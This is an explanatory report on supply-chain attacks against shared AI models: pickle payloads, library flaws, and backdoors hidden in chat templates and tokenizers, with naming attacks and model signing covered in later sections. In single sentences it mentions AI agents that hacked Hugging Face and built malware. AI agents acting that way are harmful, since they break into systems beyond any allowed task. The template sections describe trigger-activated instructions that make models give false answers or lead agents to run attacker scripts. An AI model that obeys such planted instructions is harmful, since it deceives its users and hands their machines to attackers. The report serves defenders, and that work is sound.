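In 2023 the security company Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library for Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI. The auditors found no flaw that would let a file run code. They found loose wording in the specification and missing checks that would have let one file be valid in two formats at once, and the developers fixed both problems. The audit covers only the code as it stood at the time, but the format is so simple that the library has little code in which mistakes could occur.

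Converting older models is also risky, because a converter has to open the pickle before it can write a safetensors file. Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks* reports that the security firm HiddenLayer found a way to take over Hugging Face's conversion service. An attacker could have hijacked any model that a user submitted and used the service's identity to propose changes to any repository on the hub. A hijacked converter could produce a valid safetensors file containing weights the attacker chose.

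Current versions of Transformers save models in the safer safetensors format by default, but older files are slower to disappear. Nguyen and colleagues found that only four of 24 models fine-tuned from one flagged sentiment classifier had moved to safetensors. These models all belong to one family, which is hardly typical because its base model has a flagged pickle file. But the researchers also cite Siddiq and colleagues, who found that unsafe formats remain common across model hubs.

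### What safetensors leaves open

Safetensors protects only the weight files, and a repository holds other kinds of files too. The agent-built malware of November 2026 could run from Python files before the library had read any weights, so storing the weights as safetensors would not have stopped it. GGUF files and chat templates need separate protections. The libraries that load models can also have flaws, and in 2026 researchers disclosed serious ones in two Hugging Face libraries.

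A flaw in Transformers let a malicious publisher run code on a user's machine even when `trust_remote_code` was off. Many organisations forbid their staff to turn that option on and assume that loading a model is then safe, according to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*. Pluto's researchers found that the library copied every entry in a model's `config.json` into its own settings, including entries that only the library should control. One of those settings determined where Transformers fetched optional code for speeding up a model. A publisher could point it to their own package, which Transformers would download and run without a warning.

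Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, about six months after the flaw first shipped. Press coverage followed in June, when *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) repeated Pluto Security's figure of 232 million downloads of affected versions. That number greatly overstates how many people were at risk, because automated systems download the same library repeatedly and the attack worked only on machines that also had the optional `kernels` package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto Security replies that `kernels` is standard on GPU servers, which hold the most valuable credentials. The package may also have come preinstalled on many of those servers, in which case 1.7 million is too low. These figures measure exposure but don't show whether anyone exploited the flaw.

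Sources disagree about which versions had the flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security, which traced the flaw through the code, says it began with 4.56.0. Users should upgrade in either case, but nearly three months after the fix, affected versions still made up around 23% of weekly downloads.

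In July 2026 the security company Zafran described three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, which has about seven million downloads a month. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in all three, the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so a repository could pass the check and still deliver code afterwards. One of the flaws depended on a gap of about 0.3 seconds between two downloads, and an attack on it would have succeeded only occasionally. Hugging Face had already released a fix on 1 May that moved the check to the moment when the code loads. Its security team has also acknowledged a similar flaw that Zafran reported in Transformers.

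Developers can fix bugs like these, but safetensors' checks don't detect a backdoor in the weights because they don't test how the weights make the model behave.

### Whether fine-tuned models inherit the danger

To measure how far malicious model files spread, Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for the exact names of the 16,977 flagged models in Protect AI's database. They found 3,757 of the names (22.1%) in at least one project, with 21,313 mentions across 5,040 code repositories. They also found 185 software packages from projects that mention flagged models, and 1,239 apps on Hugging Face that use at least one flagged model.

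Code that mentions a flagged model doesn't necessarily load a dangerous file. If a repository offers its weights in both formats, Transformers loads the safetensors version rather than the pickle. Most of the flagged models in the database also haven't been shown to be malicious, so the figures mainly measure how many developers keep using a model despite a warning or without seeing one.

Nguyen and colleagues then followed the `base_model` tags. They found that 136 of the flagged models had fine-tuned children, 419 in total, and that 43 of the children were flagged too. They conclude from links like these that vulnerabilities can pass down through fine-tuning. Their main example is the text classifier with 24 children. It has more than 655,000 downloads, and scanners flagged it because its pickle could run code when loaded. Most of the children had not been scanned, but 20 still used the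 older format, and several triggered warnings about the functions their pickles import. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the parent's vulnerability may have spread.

A payload in a pickle is unlikely to pass from a parent model to a fine-tuned one. When someone loads the parent, Python carries out the instructions in its file, including any payload. Afterwards, only the model remains in memory, as grids of numbers and the code that uses them. Training changes the numbers, and the library saves the result by writing a completely new file from what is in memory, which no longer includes the payload. The payload may have stolen the fine-tuner's passwords when it ran, but it isn't in her model. If the new file is also a pickle, that is because her software saved it in that format.

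The study's figures support this. Of the 3,765 flagged models that name a parent, only 57 (less than 2%) have a parent that is also flagged. (The 57 and the 43 should match, since both count flagged children of flagged parents, but the difference is too small to matter here.) Gaps in scanning could hide some flagged parents, but hardly enough to reverse the result.

About 10% of the children of flagged models are also flagged, whereas the database's 16,977 models make up less than 1% of the hub. This could be because parent and child models tend to be made with the same software. People who fine-tune YOLO11 generally use Ultralytics' own tools, which save models as pickles, so parent and child can trigger the same rule without having any code in common. The import warnings have a similar explanation. Hugging Face's training software saves a harmless pickle of training settings next to each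 fine-tuned model, and that file imports several functions. To find out whether suspicious code was inherited, a researcher could list the functions in each child's pickle, without running it, and check for any suspicious ones from the parent's file.

Harmful code can reach a descendant in other ways. Someone may copy the parent's files into a new repository. A payload that has run on a fine-tuner's computer could tamper with whatever they save next, although none of the cases above involved this. Keras lets a model's maker build a custom Python step into the model, and anyone who fine-tunes and saves the whole model also saves that step. With models that need `trust_remote_code`, the child's settings often keep pointing to the Python files in the parent's repository. A user who loads the child then runs whatever code is there at the time, unless the settings specify a fixed version.

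Adapters create the most direct exposure, because loading one also loads the base model's file. If that file is a malicious pickle and nothing blocks it, the payload runs even if the adapter is a clean safetensors file.

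## Chat templates, tokenizers and settings that alter a model

A model can act as if it had a backdoor even when its repository holds untouched weights in a safetensors file. The cause may be the chat template or the tokenizer, which load along with the weights. The template formats everything the model reads, and the tokenizer converts everything the model produces back to text.

### What happens out of the user's sight

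Besides its markers, a chat template often adds a system message, which contains instructions that models learn to give more authority than the user's words. The chat window shows only the question and the reply, so the user doesn't see any extra instructions the template adds.

Templates are programs written in Jinja2, a language with loops and conditions. The one for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, and it runs every time someone adds a message. Publishers need conditions for ordinary purposes, such as describing tools to the model only when the user has some. But a condition can also add an instruction only when the user's message contains a particular phrase.

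Most chat templates can't reach the operating system. JFrog knows of only one public case in which loading a GGUF file could run code through its template. It depended on a flaw in the llama-cpp-python library, which version 0.2.72 fixed. Attackers who write malicious templates today therefore usually try to steer the model instead.

The tokenizer's main part is its vocabulary, a list that pairs each token with a number. The tokenizer converts the prompt into numbers, the model predicts more numbers, and the tokenizer converts those back into text. If someone changes the text paired with one number, the model's predictions stay the same but the user receives different words. Tokenizer files can also change by accident. Trend Micro's *When Tokenizers Drift* warns that the same text may then take two or three times as many tokens, which raises the cost of running the model.

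Default settings for generating text usually matter less. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and these settings control how the software picks one. Poor settings can make answers erratic or repetitive, but they don't normally let anyone insert an instruction.

### How a GGUF file is put together

A safetensors repository keeps its template and tokenizer in separate text files. GGUF packs everything into one file, in this order:

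1. A short header gives the format's version and the number of entries to follow.
2. The metadata holds the model's design, the tokenizer's vocabulary and the chat template. It can now hold settings for picking tokens as well, as Random Chaos' *GGUF Bundles Models Well, But Tool Grammars and Think Tokens Are Missing* notes.
3. A table lists each grid of weights and its position in the file.
4. The weights themselves come last.

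Programs that run GGUF models read only the positions listed in the file's tensor table. Someone can add extra data after the last tensor, even a complete program, and the model will load and answer as before. The safetensors library would reject a safetensors file with extra data at the end.

Laboratories typically publish full-precision weights and leave the quantized copies to volunteers, so many users get their chat template from someone they don't know. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hub had about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files in April 2026. GGUF made up 89.5% of the hub's quantized models.

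A user can't reliably check a GGUF template on the repository's web page. *Chat Template Editor*, a tool hosted on Hugging Face, cautions that the hub takes the template from one arbitrary GGUF file, so the template shown may differ from the one in the file a user downloads. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, which described malicious GGUF templates in July 2025, warned that attackers could make the hub display a clean template while users download a malicious one.

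### What tampering can do

Fogel and colleagues tested template attacks on 18 open models from seven families. They added an instruction to each model's template that a trigger phrase would activate, and left the weights unchanged. Each model answered 500 factual questions with every combination of original or altered template, with and without the trigger. On average, the models answered 90% correctly with the original template and no trigger, but only 15% with the altered template and the trigger. With just the altered template or just the trigger, average accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of normal, so an ordinary test of the altered model would not have revealed the attack.

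The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. One model gave Sydney as the capital of Australia.

Models that follow instructions well seem more vulnerable, since the attack is an instruction. Among the Llama models, accuracy after the trigger was 19% for the smallest (1 billion weights) and 0.2% for the largest (70 billion). Qwen3-4B was least affected, with 68% accuracy. The study doesn't establish that skill at following instructions causes the difference.

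The choice of inference engine, the program that runs a model, made little difference. The researchers repeated the test with three models on four engines. Accuracy after the trigger was between 2% and 10% every time, because all four engines apply the template before passing the input to the model.

Results were more mixed for agents, which are models that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. On one benchmark, the altered template got three models to carry out the attacker's task in 19%, 61% and 69% of attempts. On another, the rates were 16%, 34% and 83%, but the first two models picked the attacker's tool in 6% and 17% of attempts even with a clean template. Most of the defences tested were designed for malicious instructions in emails or web pages, and they barely helped because a template's instruction arrives as part of the system message. One defence cut the 83% rate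 to 36%, but it left the model unable to complete any of its legitimate tasks.

Tampering with a tokenizer is even simpler. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, a report from the security company HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) changed single vocabulary entries and left the weights alone. One change redirected requests through another server when a model wrote a web address. Others replaced a harmless command with a destructive one, or added a second action to every action the model took. The method works on models in the safetensors, GGUF and ONNX formats.

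These were demonstrations without success rates. A changed entry is also easier for a user to notice than a conditional template, because it takes effect every time the model uses that token. When Divyanshu swapped the command, the model named the substitute in its reply.

### The scan of November 2026

On 26 November 2026 a researcher searched all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for such tampering and found five malicious models, all of them GGUF files, from two accounts (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). The hub had 226,310 repositories with GGUF files at the time (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*), so about 1 in 45,000 was malicious.

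The account Mir2k uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November. Each had a Windows program attached after the weights, but the templates were still clean. On 26 November the account replaced the templates with ones that made the models begin every answer with a command. A user who ran the command would start the hidden program, which can steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. Loading or chatting with the models did not by itself start the program.

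The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen model for people interested in security. When the user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a fake system instruction telling agents to download and run a script. This could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

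The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, and Faisal reports a count of 2,807 the next day. The "2400+ victims" in the title of Düzgün's report is misleading because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as the report acknowledges. One person can download a model several times, and many who downloaded these five would never have run the command or used an agent. Mir2k's two models account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, and ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out that copies from before 26 November contain the program without the template that activates it. The number of infected computers is unknown. Faisal calls 2,428 an upper bound on the number of users affected, but more could be affected because downloads continued and people can pass a file on.

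Hugging Face had disabled public access to all five model repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). A copy of one timdedid model was still available that day on Ollama, another model-sharing site, where it had 173 downloads. Its hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, matched that of the malicious file. Removing a repository also doesn't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

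The rate of 1 in 45,000 covers only what the scan could detect. Düzgün looked for suspicious templates and hidden data, so the scan would have missed a backdoor in the weights or a changed word in a tokenizer's vocabulary. It also left out private repositories and other sites. It covered only a single day, and Mir2k's models show that a template can change from harmless to malicious overnight.

Two earlier searches covered GGUF templates. In January 2026 a researcher at the software company Splunk found no malicious ones, and Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* called the danger "plausible but currently unexploited". *Canary*, a small unsigned project from 2026, reported 24 malicious templates.

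| Search | GGUF models or repositories | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Hodgkinson | 156,838 | No malicious templates |
| *Canary* | About 185,000 | 24 templates with dangerous content |
| Düzgün | 226,310 | 5 malicious models |

The three results are hard to compare because the searches counted different things. Twenty of the 24 templates in *Canary* contain code that would run only in a vulnerable loader, so they should be harmless on up-to-date software. The other four steer the model, and the one the project describes most fully comes from a repository with "test" in its name. The project says its findings call for review and don't prove a model malicious, but its headline reports 24 malicious templates and no false positives. The November models are better evidence of criminal intent, since Mir2k's carried a working password stealer.

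### A backdoor with clean weights

These cases don't fit neatly into the three kinds of compromise. A template is a program, but a malicious one need not harm the computer that runs it. The model misbehaves even though its weights are exactly what the laboratory released.

Whether this is a backdoor depends on what counts as the model. The weights alone have no backdoor, but Fogel and colleagues treat the weights and template as one artefact, which does have hidden behaviour that appears only with a trigger. Their view is more useful for deciding whether to trust a download, because people use the whole package. By the same definition, timdedid's models had a backdoor and Mir2k's did not, since Mir2k's printed the command in every answer.

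The location of the fault still matters for testing and repair. A laboratory might test downloaded weights with its own trusted template and find nothing, while users who run the original file get the altered behaviour. Tests therefore need to use the same template, tokenizer and settings as the finished product. Repair is much easier than for a backdoor in the weights, because replacing the template removes the harmful instruction completely, without retraining.

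### Whether descendants inherit these files

A tampered chat template or vocabulary is more likely to survive fine-tuning than a malicious payload in a pickle file. The person fine-tuning a model usually loads the parent's tokenizer, including its template, and saves both with the new weights. NVIDIA notes that tokenizers usually stay the same when people retrain a model, and Divyanshu warns that a tampered vocabulary would carry over to any model derived from the base. Software that converts a model to GGUF also copies the template and vocabulary into the new file.

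Repositories on the hub often copy chat templates. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates in the 180,000 or so GGUF repositories, or one for every 58 repositories on average. A malicious template in a popular parent model could therefore spread widely. The copying also makes review manageable, since a few people could read 3,130 templates within months.

Nobody has yet documented a malicious template or tokenizer passing from one person's model to another's. The identical timdedid models don't count, because one account uploaded all three. How far such tampering could spread would probably depend heavily on where it occurs. Other models are rarely derived from quantized copies, so a bad template in a GGUF file mostly endangers the people who download that file or a re-upload of it. A bad template in a full-precision parent model could reach its fine-tunes and then their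 quantized copies.

### Comparing, pinning and rebuilding

The most direct check is to compare a file's template with the one the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this line by line, so an added condition shows up as extra lines. But the tool also flags edits that organisations often have good reasons to make, such as fixing a bug or adding a safety instruction.

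In a September 2026 survey of 400 popular GGUF repositories, the comparison often failed and sometimes raised a false alarm. The survey used *ggufdoctor*, an open-source checking tool, and could compare only 185 of the repositories with their source model. Of the rest, 71 named no parent, 59 named one that no longer exists on the hub, and others had a parent with restricted access or no template. Of the 185 compared, 26 (14.1%) gave the model a different prompt from the original. None of these differences points to an attack. Most affected how the model receives its tools, and one was in a GGUF file from Qwen's own developers.

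*ggufdoctor* compares the prompts that two templates produce for ten sample conversations, so harmless rewording in the code doesn't raise an alarm. It could miss an instruction that is added only when a conversation contains a phrase absent from all ten samples. Comparing the code itself would catch the addition but raise more false alarms. Tokenizers should be easier to check, since a fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's vocabulary and any changed entry would need an explanation.

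Pinning a version, which means always loading one exact commit, protects against later changes. Someone who had pinned Mir2k's first upload would never have received the malicious template, but they would still have had the hidden program on their disk, because it was there from the start. Similarly, KIberblick points out that a matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed, not that it is harmless.

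Rebuilding the file deals with both problems. Düzgün released gguf-radar, a program that removes data the model doesn't use and produces a clean file with the same weights. KIberblick recommended reading the code first and running it in isolation, because the program was only two days old. A user can also keep the file and have the inference engine apply a template they have reviewed, as ThreatRoundup suggests. That would have stopped both November campaigns, but it does not protect against a tampered vocabulary. Making a new GGUF file from the laboratory's own weights, tokenizer and template avoids all of the volunteer's changes.

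For now, users mostly have to do these checks themselves. Fogel and colleagues uploaded a model with a malicious template to Hugging Face, and it passed every scan. When they reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, the maker of a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for the models they download. The abstract of a November 2026 talk listed by OWASP (2026), a software security organisation, still describes the template as the one component that none of the hub's scanners checks. The speakers released their own scanner and want publishers to sign templates separately.

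## Impersonated models, abandoned names and signatures

A signature only helps users who know whose signature to expect, and most people on a hub identify a model by its name. That name has two parts, the account and the model, as in `google/gemma-7b`. Hugging Face allows only one account called `google`, but anyone can register an account name that nobody holds, and any account can call its own model `gemma-7b`. The library uses the name to find the files, but the name doesn't prove who made them or that they haven't changed since last week.

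A user can end up with the wrong model in several ways:

- **Lookalike names.** An attacker picks a name that resembles a well-known publisher or model.
- **False claims of descent.** An uploader says, in the model's name or its `base_model` field, that it derives from a respected model when it doesn't.
- **Re-registered accounts.** The original owner gives up an account and a stranger takes over its name.
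- **Stolen access.** The account is the right one, but someone else is uploading to it. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, cite the discovery of 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let strangers publish under other people's names.

Some attackers use the hub only to store malware and don't impersonate any model. An Android campaign did this in early 2026, and better evidence of who makes models would not have protected its victims.

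### Lookalike names

On 7 May 2026 HiddenLayer found malware in `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, a repository that reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository's model card copied the one for OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a program from the repository. On Windows, the program installed software that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, but it failed on Linux and macOS.

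The repository recorded about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated to make the repository look legitimate. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that seemed automatically generated, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer does not say how many computers were infected, and downloading the files did no harm unless someone ran the program.

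Some of the same suspicious accounts followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories containing a nearly identical program on 24 April. Five had names indicating that they contained GGUF files, including one for a Qwen model supposedly distilled from Claude. The uploads were presented as derivatives of famous models rather than as the work of a known publisher. Volunteers upload so many real derivatives under similar names that these would not have looked odd.

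Fake copies of Alibaba's Qwen2 turned up in October 2026, and Pluto Security found that they were mining cryptocurrency for an attacker. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, an article on a Russian security news site, that one of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. A fake doesn't have to work as a model, because the attacker's program may already be running by the time a user notices that the fake can't answer questions.

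Researchers have also searched the hub systematically for lookalikes. In work presented in June 2025, they compared models with the 100 most downloaded ones and datasets with the 100 most popular at the time, and also examined organisation accounts:

| What they searched | Number searched | Lookalikes | Share that seemed malicious or deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% |
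| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2%, based on a sample |
| Organisations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% |

The researchers call all 1,574 models "potentially malicious", but only about 164 of them showed suspicious and harmful characteristics. That is roughly one in 6,200 of the models searched. The true number of impostors could be higher, because the search would have missed imitations of models outside the top 100.

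Spelling is also a weaker clue to impersonation for models than for ordinary software, where a name one or two letters away from a popular package's is suspicious. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of naming conventions, found that small differences are normal in model names, which contain sizes, versions and formats. A program that compares spellings will therefore miss some impostors, and would probably have missed `Open-OSS`, which isn't a misspelling of `openai`. The 2023 study had no example of a lookalike attack on a model hub. A year later, Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* described Hugging Face accounts posing as well-known organisations.

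### Names that change hands

Even a correctly typed name can lead to the wrong files. When someone deletes a Hugging Face account, the account name becomes available again. A stranger can register it and upload a model under the old model's name, and any program that fetches the model by name will receive the stranger's files. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described this problem in *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025).

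If an owner deletes an account, users get some warning because programs that need its models stop working until someone claims the name. Users may get no warning if the models are transferred first. Suppose a company buys a smaller one, moves the smaller company's models to its own account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones, so existing software keeps working. If a stranger then registers the old account name and creates a model with the same name as before, the redirect stops and the same line of code downloads the stranger's version.

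Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services whose catalogues include models from Hugging Face. Both catalogues still listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell and deployed it. Both times they gained access to the environment running the model, which on Google's service was a container with limited reach. On Microsoft's service they obtained the permissions of the customer's endpoint. They also found thousands of GitHub repositories that refer to names anyone could claim. They report no criminal use of the method.

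Saraf and Balassiano told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans every day for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks those models from being deployed. The scans should catch most abandoned names, but they might miss one that a stranger claims between scans, because it might no longer look abandoned. Saraf and Balassiano also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they describe no comparable change at either company and warn that the risk remains. Hugging Face could remove most of that risk by permanently retiring the names of deleted accounts that had published models.

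Abandoned names also make the record of a model's origins less reliable. The *ggufdoctor* survey found that some popular GGUF repositories name a parent model that no longer exists on the hub. If the parent's account is also gone, a stranger could register its name and become the recorded source of a popular model. The danger is greater for an adapter, because loading one also downloads its base model by name.

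### Pinning a version

Pinning a model to one commit protects against a change of owner. A commit's 40-character identifier is a hash that Git, the version-control system behind the hub, calculates from the files and their history. Nobody knows a practical way to make different files match an existing identifier. If a stranger has since taken over the account, the new repository won't contain the pinned commit and the download will fail.

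A pin shows only that the files are the version someone chose earlier. A user who had pinned the fake Privacy Filter would have received the same malware every time. Users also rely on the hub to supply the right files for the commit, unless their own software recalculates the hashes after downloading.

It is easy to pin a model incompletely. An adapter and its base model are in separate repositories, so each needs its own pin. The branch name "main" doesn't work as a pin, nor does a version label that the publisher can move, because the files it refers to can change. Someone also has to update pins from time to time, since a pinned model doesn't receive corrections.

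A pin can't bring back files their owner has deleted. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning a model and then keeping a copy in storage the organisation controls. They also suggest searching the organisation's code for model names, including in often overlooked places such as default settings and comments.

### How a publisher signs a model

Users who pin a commit must still decide which one to trust. The publisher can vouch for the files directly by signing them with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

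Hugging Face already lets publishers sign their commits with GPG, an older encryption program, but they must keep the private key safe for as long as they use it. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, avoids this by using each key only briefly. It works with OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format for model signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation. Publishers who prefer traditional keys or company certificates can use those with OMS too. With Sigstore, the process goes like this:

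1. A program calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The program creates a new pair of keys, and the publisher logs in to an existing account, for example with Google or Microsoft.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account. It typically expires after ten minutes.
4. The program signs the manifest with the private key. The publisher never needs this key again, so there is no long-lived key for a thief to steal.
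5. Sigstore records the signing in a public log. Anyone can read the log, and nobody can remove entries without detection.
6. The publisher uploads the signature, the certificate and proof of the log entry in a small file beside the model.

To check the model, the user's software recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and verifies the signature. It must also confirm that the certificate names the expected publisher.

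The manifest should cover the whole model, including its settings, tokenizer and chat template. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends this over separate signatures for each file, which would be harder for users to check. If someone then changed only the template, as Mir2k did, the publisher's signature would no longer verify, even with the weights unchanged.

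If an attacker gets into a publisher's Google account and signs a malicious model, the log will contain an entry that the publisher didn't make, but someone has to notice it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a monitor that anyone with a GitHub repository can run. A simpler service that would send publishers alerts was only a proposal.

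Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the signing of several models on a powerful server with 240 gigabytes of memory:

| Model | Size of all files | Time to hash and sign |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14 GB | 1.4 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 GB | 1.5 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 GB | 2 minutes 48 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes 21 seconds |

Hashing takes nearly all the time for the large models, and it slows down sharply once the files no longer fit in memory. Checking a signature requires the same hashing plus about six milliseconds. An ordinary computer would take longer, but a few more minutes is little compared with the hours a user spends downloading a 263-gigabyte model.

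### What a signature proves

Once a publisher has signed a model, a hub or a reseller can't alter the files without breaking the signature. This protection depends on publishers signing their own models, because an intruder who controls the hub could misuse the hub's signature. AI agents hacked one hub, Hugging Face, in July 2026, as Stokel-Walker (2026) mentions in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

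A valid signature doesn't prove that the right person signed. The blog Educated Guesswork describes this as the basic problem with code signing, because an operating system can verify that someone signed a program but can't determine who should have. The people behind `Open-OSS` could have signed their files with a new Google account, and the signature would have been valid. To reject the files, a user's software would have needed a rule that only OpenAI may sign Privacy Filter.

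Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a hub could confirm publishers' identities itself, so that signing happens automatically when they upload a model. But if the certificate contained only the account name, a stranger who re-registered an abandoned name could sign as its previous owner. The hub could prevent this by adding to the certificate a permanent account number that it never reissues.

A signature also doesn't show where the user got the files. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that if a publisher signs a file once and uploads it to two sites, the signatures are identical. For models this is mostly an advantage, since a user can check a copy from any site against the original publisher's signature.

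A signature also doesn't show how a model behaves, as the example of the backdoored contract adapter illustrated. Even an honest publisher can unknowingly sign a flawed model. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, reportedly fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with the training of a model. If the company had signed that model after the sabotage, the signature would still have been valid. A signature does make it hard for the signer to deny having published those exact files, which matters much more to a company with a reputation than to someone using a disposable account.

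A signature covers only the exact files that were signed, so when a volunteer quantizes a signed model, the laboratory's signature doesn't cover the new files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) takes its title from this gap. The volunteer can sign the new files, but that signature only identifies the volunteer and doesn't show that they started from the laboratory's weights. If the volunteer publishes the exact software version and settings, and the software produces identical output each time, someone else can check by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes.

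### The argument for signing models now

Meiklejohn and colleagues, two of whom help maintain Sigstore, argue that attackers are already exploiting weaknesses in the model supply chain and that defences are urgently needed. They doubt that technology can prevent most of these attacks, since nobody has managed to stop malware, lookalike names or leaked passwords elsewhere. They recommend making misconduct easier to detect instead.

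They follow the example of Certificate Transparency, a system engineers created after the 2011 hack of DigiNotar. DigiNotar issued certificates, which browsers use to tell genuine websites from impostors. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs. It doesn't stop a company from issuing a false certificate, but the website's real owner can find it in the logs and object.

They consider three objections. The first is that open models have more urgent problems. The second is that the tools are changing too quickly to build defences around them. They reply that hubs can adopt signing without changing the underlying software. The third is that any workable solution adds too much overhead, which they rebut convincingly with their timings.

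The objection about urgency is harder to dismiss. The researchers say signing protects against someone uploading an altered version of a model or taking control of the hub, but that it is even easier for an attacker to persuade people to use a malicious model in the first place. The uploaders of the fake Privacy Filter and the malicious GGUF files of November 2026 did this from their own accounts. Signing would have stopped them only if users or the hub had refused models without the expected signature. In their conference slides, Meiklejohn and colleagues present signing as only a first step that provides "a basic notion of integrity".

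The July intrusion strengthens the case for signing because it shows that a compromised hub is a realistic danger. Signing also takes so little effort that it is worthwhile even if other measures are more urgent.

### Signed statements of how a model was made

Besides a list of files, a publisher can sign claims about a model. CoSAI describes claims about the model's properties, such as its score on a test, and claims about its origin, which take the form "model X has been generated by following process P with inputs I". Ordinary software has a framework for claims about origin, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that SLSA build statements record which system built the software, the instructions and settings it used, and the hashes of the components that went in.

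For a fine-tuned model, the training system would record the hashes of the base model, the dataset and the training program. After training, it would hash the new weights and sign a statement linking them to those inputs. A user could then look up the base model's statement and trace the chain back from there. For a merge, the statement would list every parent model.

A statement that identifies a model's parent by its hash would be much better evidence of descent than the `base_model` field, because nobody could substitute another model by taking over an abandoned account. If someone later found poisoned examples in a dataset, investigators could search these statements for every model trained on that exact version.

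How trustworthy a statement about a model is depends on who signs it. People who write and sign statements about models they trained can lie. CoSAI's answer is to let users decide whom to trust and stop trusting anyone they catch making a false claim. It is safer for a separate training service to produce the statement automatically, because a dishonest trainer would also have to compromise the service. But many volunteers train on their own computers, where they control everything.

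Even a truthful statement doesn't show that a model is safe. The maker of the contract adapter could use an honest training service and get an accurate statement that identifies the poisoned dataset by its hash. If nobody else has seen the dataset, the hash reveals nothing about its contents.

Companies often want to keep their training data private. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that a company publish a cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes the contents of a dataset without revealing them. The company could later prove that a particular item was or wasn't in the dataset. But the commitment doesn't prove that the company trained the model on exactly that data. Proving this without disclosing the data is much harder, and no existing method has been shown to work efficiently for large models.

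Chains of signed statements will have gaps for a long time. CoSAI acknowledges many publishers will have nothing to sign about earlier stages, and advises organisations to plan for partial records. In September 2025 the OMS software could sign files, but support for statements of origin was planned for a later release.

### Who signs and who checks

Fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face use its GPG signing, according to studies from 2023 and 2024 that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite. Those figures are old and don't cover OMS. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) similarly found that the hub's safeguards in general were incomplete or not widely adopted.

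The history of other software suggests that few people sign their work when signing is optional and inconvenient. PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, dropped support for a similar kind of signature in 2023 because few people used it and many of the signatures could not be verified. Maven Central, a collection of Java packages, however, requires signatures. Sigstore may do better as an optional system because it takes less work. Sigstore users interviewed for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) mentioned ease of use more than any other advantage, although six reported difficulties with the public log.

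Nvidia, the clearest example of adoption, has used OMS to sign every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. These are one company's models on its own site, where it controls the whole publishing process. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it could offer automatic signing to far more publishers.

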